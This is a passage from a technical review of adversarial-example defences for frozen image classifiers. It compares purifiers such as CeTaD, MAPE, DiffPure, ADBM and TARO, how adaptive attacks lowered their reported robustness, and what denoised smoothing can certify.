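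For an emergency repair from ten images, 44% is impressive. Whether an operator should install it depends on how many of the inputs are attacked, since the defender also damages the clean ones. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are attacked. Without a defender the model's overall accuracy is $93.75(1-p)$, and with the BERT defender it is $68.75(1-p)+44.34p$. The defender is better when

$$44.34\,p > 25\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{25}{69.34} \approx 36\%$$

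The same calculation gives about 27% for the ViT defender, which lowers clean accuracy by 10.94 points and raises accuracy under attack by 30.27. The BERT defender overtakes the ViT one only when half of all inputs are attacked.

| Share of inputs attacked | No defender | ViT defender | BERT defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 54.1% |

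Few services receive attacks on a quarter of their inputs. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an error an attacker chose may do much more harm than an ordinary one. If it does ten times as much, the break-even point falls to about 5% for BERT and 3.5% for ViT. An operator could also switch the defender on only during an attack, or only for inputs that look suspicious, provided the switching is reliable.

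### One attack, and one kind of attacker

Each CeTaD experiment trains and tests the defender on a single attack method, so the results do not measure protection against several attacks at once. Wu and colleagues describe the method as able to adapt rapidly to various attacks, but the StAdv result, where CeTaD raised accuracy from 0.39% to only 17.38%, does not support this claim. Part of the reason may be that undoing a shifted edge takes a much larger correction than removing faint noise. A single defender that matched both the 44.34% and the 17.38% would have a union accuracy of at most 17.38%.

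The main tests also use only transfer attacks, built on $M$ before the defender exists, so the 44.34% measures how much of their damage the defender undoes. In a two-round pilot, which the paper calls a "continuous attack", the attacker returns after the first defence is in place. The pilot supports the idea that an operator could keep tuning the defence as attacks change. That would be valuable because a defence that changes every 14 minutes is closer to the moving target Goodfellow recommends than a network that takes hours to update. But two rounds cannot show whether the operator would keep up over twenty, or whether each repair would further reduce clean accuracy. They are also a poor substitute for a thorough adaptive attack on the finished defence.

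Such an attack would be easy to run, because tuning CeTaD already passes gradients through $M$ into $D$. An attacker with both networks would only need to extend that computation back to the pixels.

### When the attacker targets both networks

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier purifier, HGD, which learns to make the classifier's outputs for the cleaned image match those for the original, unattacked image. An ordinary denoiser, trained to make the image look right, leaves a little noise behind, and the classifier amplifies this noise layer by layer until its answer is wrong. HGD won first place, by a large margin, in a competition for defences at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

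Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network. They needed no special technique, since HGD is differentiable and uses no randomness. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, stricter than in the original tests, the attack reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% and could make the system output any class the attacker wanted. Athalye and Carlini argue that security against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is of little use, because any serious attacker would consider that there might be one.

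A purifier can even make a robust model weaker. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, put several published purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. Against white-box attacks on the combined system, the classifiers often did worse with a purifier than without one. The limit on the perturbation applies to the purifier's input but not to its output, so a small change to the input can cause a larger change in the output. In one test, the purifier increased the images' average ℓ1 distance from the originals from 7.51 to 18.68.

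Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the training examples, which developers usually build against the classifier alone and don't update as the purifier changes. Rebuilding the examples against the full system during training made two of the purifiers significantly more robust but did not eliminate the loss. Their method, JATP, also trains the purifier to keep the classifier's internal features stable under attack, and adds a penalty that keeps the purifier's output close to the clean image. It reduced the loss of robustness more than the earlier purifiers did.

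Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, had already followed this reasoning to its end. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Their version, AAA, puts an autoencoder $G_\phi$ in front of a frozen classifier $F$ and applies the min-max formula of adversarial training to the pair, updating only the autoencoder:

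$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(F(G_\phi(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

One autoencoder protected three CIFAR-10 classifiers because its training switched between them at random. The table compares it with adversarial training of each classifier separately. The attack is 20-step PGD on the whole system, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and ten restarts.

| Classifier | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, AAA | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, AAA |
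|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.49% | 80.06% | 45.89% | 45.34% |
| VGG-19 | 71.95% | 78.22% | 39.73% | 42.94% |
| Small network | 69.48% | 79.60% | 36.40% | 45.16% |

Although the number is almost the same as CeTaD's 44.34%, this is much better evidence because here the attacker knew about the defence. It also shows that freezing a classifier need not reduce robustness if developers can train a large enough network in front of it. The weaker classifiers gained most, presumably because the autoencoder has capacity they lack.

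AAA requires a full run of adversarial training, with ten PGD steps per batch, so it cannot be used to respond quickly to a new attack. Vaishnavi and colleagues also concede that it is robust only to the kind of attack it was trained on, a limitation that MultiRobustBench measured in ordinary adversarial training. AutoAttack might also lower these figures, which come from PGD alone.

Purifiers may have to trade some protection against attackers who are unaware of them for protection against attackers who adapt to them, or the reverse. *FlowPure* (2025) tested two versions of a purifier that learns a gradual path from attacked images back to clean ones. The version trained on known attacks did best against unaware attackers, with no loss of clean accuracy, but the version trained on random noise did best against fully adaptive attackers. DiffPure, a better-known purifier, also relies on random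 noise and needs no attacked images for training.

### Competing generators for several attacks

If one purifier handles one attack well, an operator could train several to cover different attacks. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators*, tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each purifier, here called a generator, produces its own repaired version of an attacked image. A discriminator network scores how much each version looks like a clean digit, and only the generator with the best score is trained on that image. In service, the best-scoring version goes to the frozen classifier. Training uses no labels and no information about which attack produced which image, so any specialisation among the generators has to emerge during training.

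The classifier had 98.7% clean accuracy. The table gives its accuracy on attacked images after repair, with as many generators as attacks.

| | 3 attacks | 5 attacks | 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators trained jointly | 84.4% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Generators trained separately, one per attack | 94.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% |

Most of the drop from three attacks to five comes from one addition, so it is weak evidence that purifiers cannot cope with variety. The three attacks were FGSM, PGD and DeepFool (a search for the smallest change that alters the answer). The next two were BIM, a repeated form of FGSM, and random noise so strong that a person can't read the digit. A generator trained on that noise alone recovered only 18.9% of the images, so including it as one attack in five would lower the overall recovery rate by about 16 points even if the system chose the right generator every time.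 The nine-attack set includes a second kind of noise that is just as destructive, so perfect choices there would recover about 78% of the images.

Accuracy was about ten points higher in every setting in the row where the attack behind each training image was known, so the generators did not divide the work well without that information. Competition between them did not improve accuracy either. A single large generator with somewhat more weights than all nine together reached 66.7%. The three-attack result was also unstable. Two repeats of the joint training gave 74.1% and 82.7%, and ten runs with a faster starting procedure ranged from 60.6% to 83.6%.

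These percentages are averages over the attacks, and union accuracy would be lower. The attacks were built against the undefended classifier, as in CeTaD's main tests. MNIST is also so easy that defences that work on it often fail on photographs.

### MAPE and attacks from unknown models

Transfer attacks also vary with the network the attacker uses as a stand-in, which the defender does not know. Liu, Xie and colleagues (*MAPE*, 2026) trained a purifier on attacks made with a single network, a ResNet-34. It protected less well against attacks made with a different network. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy was about seven points lower against those attacks.

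MAPE therefore trains the purifier on attacks built from ten different classifiers. The training program switches to another classifier for each batch, favouring those it has used least and those whose outputs differ most from the previous one's. It also varies the attacks' ℓ∞ limit at random between 4/255 and 12/255. The purifier is a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, with 6.68 million weights. Like CeTaD, it learns from the loss of a frozen classifier and predicts a correction to the image. In MAPE, the purifier subtracts this correction from the image.

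On CIFAR-10, MAPE protected the classifier almost completely against transfer attacks. It lowered clean accuracy from 95.82% to 95.37% and kept accuracy above 94% under every transfer attack in the main comparison, including attacks from two networks not used in its training. Without a defence, the classifier's accuracy fell as low as 0.04%. By the calculation used for CeTaD, MAPE's gains on attacked inputs would offset its loss on clean ones if one input in 200 were attacked.

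Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who know more. A grey-box attacker knows the design of the classifier and the purifier and has the same training data, but lacks the weights, so it trains its own copies of both networks. An adaptive attacker has the weights as well. The table shows the lowest accuracy across four or five attack methods on Mini-ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| | No defence | Adversarial training | HGD | MAPE |
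|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.37% | 58.39% | 72.41% | 74.86% |
| Transfer attack from an unfamiliar network | 0.44% | 55.59% | 62.08% | 68.80% |
| Grey-box attack | 1.07% | 29.04% | 33.38% | 51.29% |
| Adaptive attack | 0.01% | 15.42% | 0.05% | 0.11% |

MAPE's break-even point is about 2% of inputs under the transfer attack and 3% under the grey-box attack. Under the adaptive attack it is about 94%, so the purifier is close to useless. Adversarial training keeps some accuracy under this attack but loses a lot of accuracy on clean images.

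Liu and colleagues reply that transfer attacks are the most common in practice and that other purifiers of this type fail in the same way. The first point is somewhat convincing for a purifier on a company's server, since the grey-box result suggests that keeping only the weights secret gives a good deal of protection. It is less convincing for a purifier in a car or phone that attackers can buy. Liu and colleagues also left out query attacks, which threaten public servers.

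The "multi-source" in MAPE's full title refers to the networks that the attacks come from. All the attacks add faint ℓ∞ noise and differ mainly in how they search for it. The tests include no StAdv, ReColor or patch attacks, so MAPE does not address the problem of varied attacks that MultiRobustBench raised.

### Moving a plug-in to another model

A trained plug-in would be more useful if an operator could move it to a new frozen model without further training. MAPE could be moved this way and still defend against transfer attacks. VGG-19, which was not used to train MAPE, kept at least 93.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with MAPE in front of it, but as little as 5.7% without it. A vision transformer kept at least 96.2% with MAPE. Processing an image took roughly 9 milliseconds, which is acceptable for most services.

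AAA, which faced harder attacks, transferred less well to new classifiers. When its autoencoder was trained only on the classifiers' loss, its output images became unrecognisable to a person, and only the classifiers it had trained with could still classify them. On MNIST, a new classifier given the autoencoder's output got only 28.75% of clean digits right. Vaishnavi and colleagues then added a penalty for differences between the output and the original image, and the new classifier reached 98.12% on clean digits and 85.33% under PGD. On CIFAR-10 the penalty was not enough, and new classifiers gained no useful robustness. It seems that a purifier can resist adaptive attacks on photographs by learning an encoding specific to the classifiers it trains with, and that this is why it transfers poorly to others.

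*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) builds on randomised smoothing and provides a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class would get a share $q$ of the votes, with $q$ above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $q = 0.9$, the guaranteed radius is about 0.32.

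An ordinary frozen classifier cannot classify such noisy images reliably, so its votes would be inconsistent. Placing a trained denoiser in front of it solves this without changing the classifier. When the developers could use the classifier's gradients to train the denoiser, the guarantees were almost as good as those of a classifier trained on noisy images from the start. Without the gradients, the guarantees were weaker, but the method could still provide them for commercial image-recognition services that return only answers. The guarantee covers only small ℓ2 perturbations, which excludes most StAdv and patch attacks. The system also has to classify each image many times.

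## Can a generative model clean attacked inputs?

A generative model trained only on ordinary images can act as a purifier, removing many attacks from an image before it is classified. This works very well if the attacker doesn't know about the purifier. But when the attacker does know, a classifier protected by DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind, labels fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and only about 3% in the hardest test.

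### Adding noise in order to remove it

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to clean images, in amounts ranging from a faint trace to enough to erase the image completely, and a network learns to estimate that noise at every level. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

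Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this kind of generator into the purifier DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to an input up to a chosen time $t^*$, where 0 means no noise and 1 means nothing but noise. It then runs the generator's noise removal from $t^*$ back to 0 and passes the result to the frozen classifier. For an attacked image $x_a$, the noisy version is

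$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually put colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, so the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 becomes 0.063. If an attacker raises a value from 0.400 to 0.463, the first step changes it to 0.438 plus noise, whereas the clean value would have become 0.379 plus noise. The difference of 0.059 is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

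More noise hides the attack better but also destroys more of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that noisy attacked images and noisy clean images become statistically more alike as $t^*$ grows. They also limit how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert \le \lVert \epsilon_a\rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma(t^*)\,C_2$$

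where $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's perturbation, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ increases with $t^*$. The last two terms are the damage done by purification, which is why $t^*$ has to stay small. In their tests the best $t^*$ ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the attack, and StAdv needed the most noise. An operator has to choose one value before knowing which attack will come.

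### The promise of protection against unseen attacks

DiffPure's generator does not train on attacked images, so its developers do not have to choose which perturbations to prepare for. It also trains without the classifier, so one purifier can serve many frozen models. Nie and colleagues compared it with adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, under attacks limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 1 in ℓ2. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

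| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure beat every network trained against a specific attack, even on that attack. The attacks were adaptive, computing gradients through the purifier and averaging them over 20 random runs. With a larger classifier, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data.

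In a side experiment, Nie and colleagues made the generator's noise removal deterministic. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness protects the classifier. In hindsight, the randomness could also have made the attack's gradients less useful without removing the adversarial examples themselves.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification", which introduced DiffPure, names two limitations. Purification is slow, and diffusion models are sensitive to colour, which the paper says leaves DiffPure unable to defend against colour-related corruptions. DiffPure was not tested against the ReColor attack, but the second limitation suggests it would do badly.

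### Better gradients, lower scores

DiffPure is difficult to attack properly because a single purification at $t^* = 0.1$ calls the network about 100 times. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every call, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. In practice, its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

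In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the purifier with a shortened version only when computing gradients. This version takes fewer, larger steps, so it is small enough to differentiate directly. With PGD and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used gradients from the shortened purifier. The accuracy of GDMP, a variant that uses the input image to guide the noise removal, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with the shortened-purifier gradients.

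Their results also show that standard tests can overstate DiffPure's robustness. AutoAttack left it with 63.60% accuracy and BPDA with 81.45%, while PGD reduced it to 46.84%. DiffPure did hold up against smaller changes, keeping 79.45% accuracy with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, about what its inventors had reported.

*DiffAttack* (2023) presents an attack built for diffusion purifiers. It attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. The attack adds a loss at each step of the purification rather than relying only on the classifier's final answer. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy under attack to 46.88%.

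Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, returned to the complete purifier and attacked it with 200 steps of PGD, using 20 random runs per step. To save memory, they used checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results when computing the gradient. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.83%, from the 71.29% first reported. Doubling the number of steps or runs changed the result by less than half a percentage point.

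Three teams using different methods got figures within about a point of each other, which is good evidence that the original figure was about 25 points too high. But all three kept the original way of counting, which turned out to be a second source of error.

### An attacker who steers the purifier

In theory, diffusion purification should output a natural image close to its input, so an attacked picture of a cat should come out as an ordinary picture of a cat. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) argue that this reasoning overlooks how the purifier finds natural images. At every step, a neural network estimates how to change the image to make it more natural. That network makes mistakes like any other, and an attacker can search for inputs that exploit those mistakes, so that the purifier itself produces the adversarial example.

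They support this with a theorem, but it largely restates in formal terms that a gradient through the whole system accounts for the purifier. The experiments are better evidence. If a standard attack can already steer the purifier, attacks designed for diffusion should add little, and that is what they found. On 256 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure classified only three fewer images correctly under the best diffusion-specific attack than under AutoAttack.

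AutoAttack had looked weak before because the gradients were wrong. Kassis and colleagues found several faults in earlier checkpointing code:

- **Time steps.** A widely used software library rounded the time steps, so the gradient could belong to a slightly different purifier from the one that had cleaned the image.
- **Guidance.** Purifiers like GDMP use the input a second time to guide the noise removal, and earlier attacks left this path out of the gradient.
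- **Random runs.** Averaging over a small number of runs gave noisy gradients.

Their own code stores the image at every step, replays the same random noise when computing the gradient, and reproduces each stored image exactly. It can also purify up to 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image at once, which makes averaging over many runs practical.

These faults also inflated the measured robustness of a newer defence, MimicDiffusion. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance path has almost no useful gradient. Its developers reported about 92% robust accuracy. When the attack included the guidance path, only 2.73% of images were classified correctly after every one of 128 purifications, and 25.78% were classified correctly by majority vote.

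### An attacker who can try again

DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, so it can lead to a correct classification of an image once and a wrong one the next time. Early tests purified the finished adversarial example once and recorded the answer. If DiffPure fails on a particular attacked image one time in ten, the image would usually pass this test as robust. But an attacker who submits it ten times has a $1-0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ chance of succeeding at least once, and 50 submissions raise the chance above 99%.

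In 2024, Wang, Fu and colleagues published the DiffHammer attack with a stricter measure that counts an image as robust only if all ten purifications give the right answer. This measure suits a login page that locks after ten attempts. DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 22.66% by this measure. Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack with corrected gradients to reduce DiffPure to 17.19% and GDMP to 7.03%.

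This count is strict because it applies at each of up to 100 steps of the attack, so one failure in as many as 1,000 purifications is enough to count against the defence. Some unattacked images would also fail at least once in ten purifications, since clean accuracy with one purification is only 89%. The 17.19% therefore reflects some chance failures as well as the attack's effect. It is still more realistic than the result of a single purification for a website where anyone can upload the same file repeatedly.

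Kassis and colleagues propose purifying several copies of each input and accepting the most common answer. If each copy fails independently one time in ten, six or more out of ten copies fail only about once in 7,000 inputs. Voting does not help once the attack makes most copies fail, because the most common answer is then wrong nearly every time. With ten copies, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. With 128 copies it kept about 48%, even though the attack also averaged its gradients over 128 runs.

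### Smooth changes survive the noise

Voting works fairly well against faint pixel noise because DiffPure's own random noise masks much of it. Changes that vary smoothly across an image are harder to mask. DiffPure's noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging over a block of 8 by 8 pixels reduces its standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.04. A good denoiser can therefore recover the block's average brightness accurately, including any change an attacker has made to it.

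Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for removing watermarks to exploit this. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a chain of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attacker optimises a separate set of weights for each pixel, as well as a direct change to the image, which the filters then smooth. The attack limits the change to a score of 0.05 on the perceptual measure LPIPS instead of using a norm.

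Even with a majority vote, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Putting an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure did not help, with accuracy at 0.78%. The attack can exceed the usual ℓ∞ limit, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 39.45%, but they do undermine the claim that DiffPure protects against unseen attacks. The team also undermined that claim by showing that StAdv with correct gradients defeats DiffPure under a majority vote, although the distortion becomes obvious on ImageNet.

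The table lists the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The classifiers differ slightly between rows.

| Test | Attack | An image counts as robust if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | one purification succeeds | about 71% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened purifier | one purification succeeds | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, full gradients | one purification succeeds | 45.83% |
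| DiffHammer | Special attack | all of ten succeed | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | all of ten succeed | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | the majority of ten succeed | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency | the majority of 128 succeed | 3.13% |

### Training the purifier on attacks

Li and colleagues trace DiffPure's weakness to its assumption that noisy attacked images are practically the same as noisy clean ones. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The noise hides the change at any one pixel, but an ℓ∞ attack can change all 3,072 colour values in a fixed pattern, and the change measured along that pattern is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise. They also point out that the bound on DiffPure's error is never smaller than the perturbation, so it does not guarantee that the purifier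 removes anything.

Their alternative, ADBM, fine-tunes the diffusion model to remove the attack together with the noise. During training, the image at noise step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + c_t\,\epsilon_a,\qquad c_t=\frac{\alpha_T\,(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_T)}$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $T$ is the highest noise step in use and $\alpha_t$ is the value of $\alpha$ at step $t$. The coefficient $c_t$ sets how much of the perturbation is left. With $T = 100$ it is 0.95 at the noisiest step, about 0.26 halfway down and zero at the end, so the model learns to remove the attack gradually.

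The perturbations come from a three-step PGD attack through the purifier on the frozen classifier. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 12 for ℓ1 and 1 for ℓ2. The adversarially trained network in the first row and ADBM were trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
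|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best on ℓ∞ | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

ADBM's gain over DiffPure is modest, averaging 4.4 points with a margin of error of about two points on each figure. The contrast with adversarial training is much larger, since the adversarially trained network's union accuracy over the three attacks can't exceed 8.48%, while ADBM's could be as high as 47.7%. Part of that advantage would disappear against a network trained on all three attack types, and counting an image as robust only if ten purifications succeed would probably lower both purifiers' scores. Even so, this is the best evidence that diffusion purifiers protect more evenly against different kinds of bounded noise than adversarial training does.

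ADBM also worked with classifiers it was not trained with. It made a different convolutional network and a vision transformer about as robust as versions of ADBM trained for those models did. AAA, the adversarially trained autoencoder, had failed to transfer to new classifiers on photographs.

Both diffusion purifiers work best when the attacker cannot access their gradients. Li and colleagues ran three query attacks and a transfer attack on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. DiffPure averaged 92.20% accuracy and ADBM 93.21%, compared with 81.38% for the best adversarially trained network. Nie and colleagues also found that attacks built on the CIFAR-10 classifier alone barely affected DiffPure, which kept 89.58% accuracy. A company that runs the purifier on its own server and limits repeated submissions could therefore benefit considerably.

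### TARO

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, published in May 2026, report high accuracy under the attacks that defeat DiffPure. TARO does not run the generator's noise removal from start to finish. It changes the image in a few small updates, and for each update it compares two attempts at denoising. One starts from a heavily noised copy of the image and gives a coarse estimate $u_c$, which has lost most of the attack but also some detail. The other starts from a lightly noised copy and gives a fine estimate $u_f$, which keeps the detail but may keep part of the attack as well. TARO then moves the image towards

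$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, the target lies between the coarse and fine estimates. Against ℓ∞ attacks, TARO did best with $\gamma = 1.5$, which puts the target beyond the fine estimate. For example, if the coarse estimate for a pixel is 0.40 and the fine one is 0.46, the target is 0.49. If $\gamma$ is too large, it amplifies whatever remains of the attack, and at $\gamma = 3$ robust accuracy fell from about 87% to 56%.

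The strongest results come from a hybrid with AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same researchers that includes a second network trained on adversarial perturbations. Under the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, the hybrid kept 90.10% accuracy and AAOpt alone kept 85.41%, while a version of DiffPure fell to 0%. The test used only 64 images, but the margin of error of around seven points is far too small to explain the difference from DiffPure. However, training the hybrid requires attacked images, which removes part of the original appeal of diffusion purification.

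Plain TARO needs no attacked images, but the evidence for it is weaker. Its accuracy was 88.27% under an ℓ∞ version of PGD that used an approximate gradient, but 71.09% in a test on 128 images where AutoAttack followed the whole series of updates. The hybrid's accuracy in the AutoAttack test was 87.50%.

Plain TARO's result under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is another reason to distrust the 88.27%, because it kept only 69.21%. That limit normally does less damage than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows changes more than three times as long. In the same comparison, DiffPure kept 82.11% under the ℓ2 attack and 51.25% under the ℓ∞ one. TARO did worse under the ℓ2 attack, which may mean that the ℓ∞ attack missed perturbations that would have worked. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two estimates raised TARO's ℓ2 figure to 88.99%.

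Tests can easily overstate the robustness of purifiers that optimise each image. Such a purifier uses gradients of its own, and common software does not track how these change with the input unless told to, so the attacker's gradient is incomplete. Wesego and Rooshenas corrected this fault and re-tested CLIPure, another purifier that optimises its input. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 91.1% to zero.

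TARO's developers took care to avoid that mistake, and removing a step that might have blocked gradients lowered its score by less than two points. However, all the TARO results given here come from its developers. DiffPure's developers also tested their own system with adaptive attacks in 2022, but within two years other teams had lowered its score by 25 points.

### A guarantee for small changes

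Denoised smoothing avoids this cycle of claims and broken defences. It takes a vote over many noisy, denoised copies of an input, with a proven ℓ2 radius within which the vote's result cannot change. The radius is derived from a worst case and depends on the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ and the share $q$ of copies that receive the winning label.

Suppose most noisy copies of an image come out as "cat", and an attacker shifts the image by a perturbation of ℓ2 length $r$. Every noisy copy shifts by the same amount. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between "cat" and "not cat", at right angles to the shift. For a share $q$ of the copies to lie on the cat side, the boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ from the image, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. After the shift, the cat share is

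$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$. No other arrangement of the classes is worse, so the guarantee holds for every attack of that length, whatever the attacker knows.

The system has to estimate $q$ from a limited number of votes. If 1,000 copies are all classified as "cat", the lower bound on $q$ at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.9931$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is about 2.46, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.46 \approx 0.62$. Getting 100,000 unanimous votes would take a hundred times the work and increase the radius by only about half, to 0.95.

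A radius of 0.95 is too small for many attacks. Noise that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. A colour change like ReColor's that moves every value by 0.02 has a length of 1.11. If StAdv shifts a dark edge so that a single pixel goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in all three colours, the length is 1.39. The guarantee covers none of these changes, even though a viewer might not notice them. Raising $\sigma$ would extend the radius, but it would also make the copies harder to classify, which would lower $q$ and clean accuracy.

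A diffusion model can serve as the denoiser, since DiffPure's first step adds the same noise as smoothing, apart from a change of contrast. At $t^* = 0.1$, $\sigma$ is about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. To certify a perturbation of length 1.74 at that noise level, $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ must exceed 10, which no realistic number of votes could establish. A majority vote over ten purifications resembles smoothing but gives no useful guarantee, because ten votes are too few to show that $q$ is high.

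### Delay and training data

Kassis and colleagues timed DiffPure on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Purifying one copy of a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds, ten copies 6.54 seconds and 128 copies 26.53 seconds, not counting classification. For an ImageNet photograph, one copy took about 7 seconds and eight copies about 25. At the rate for 128 CIFAR-10 copies, a certificate based on 1,000 fully purified copies would take about three and a half minutes.

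Li and colleagues shortened purification by using a faster sampling method, which cut noise removal from 100 steps to five, and then to one. DiffPure's average robust accuracy over three attacks was 49.1% with five steps and 49.3% with one, while ADBM's was 53.5% and 52.8%. If the time falls in proportion to the number of steps, a single step would take about 50 milliseconds on the same card. That might suit an upload service, but it is slower than MAPE's 9 milliseconds, and a car or phone has much weaker hardware. Wesego and Rooshenas list added delay as a limitation of TARO, which has to denoise the image at several noise levels for every update.

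The delay is less of an obstacle for attackers, who can prepare their images in advance. One step of the attack on CIFAR-10 took about 17 seconds with ten copies and 53 seconds with 128. A full run of 100 steps would therefore take about 30 to 90 minutes per image.

A diffusion purifier can work with any classifier, but only on the kind of data it was trained on. Nie and colleagues used different diffusion models for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces. Li and colleagues had to train new ones for SVHN and two other datasets before testing DiffPure on them. For common photographs, an operator can download a suitable model. A hospital that wants to protect a scan-reading network it cannot retrain would need a generator trained on many similar scans, and would have to check that the generator does not erase a small tumour or add one that isn't there. An operator with only ten attacked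 images and a few minutes, the situation CeTaD was designed for, could not train such a generator in time.

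## Does adapting to each input at run time help?

Some run-time defences compute a new correction for every input instead of passing all inputs through one trained purifier. In a 2022 re-test of nine such defences for image classifiers, none significantly improved on a fixed network that was already robust. Newer ones protect vision-language models well against attackers who don't know about the defence. In the few tests with attackers who do know, the defences lost between a third and nearly all of that protection.

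### One update step

Let $z$ be whatever the defence is allowed to change. For each input $x$, the defence repeats a step such as

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(z^{t} - \eta\,\nabla_z A(z^{t}, x)\big)$$

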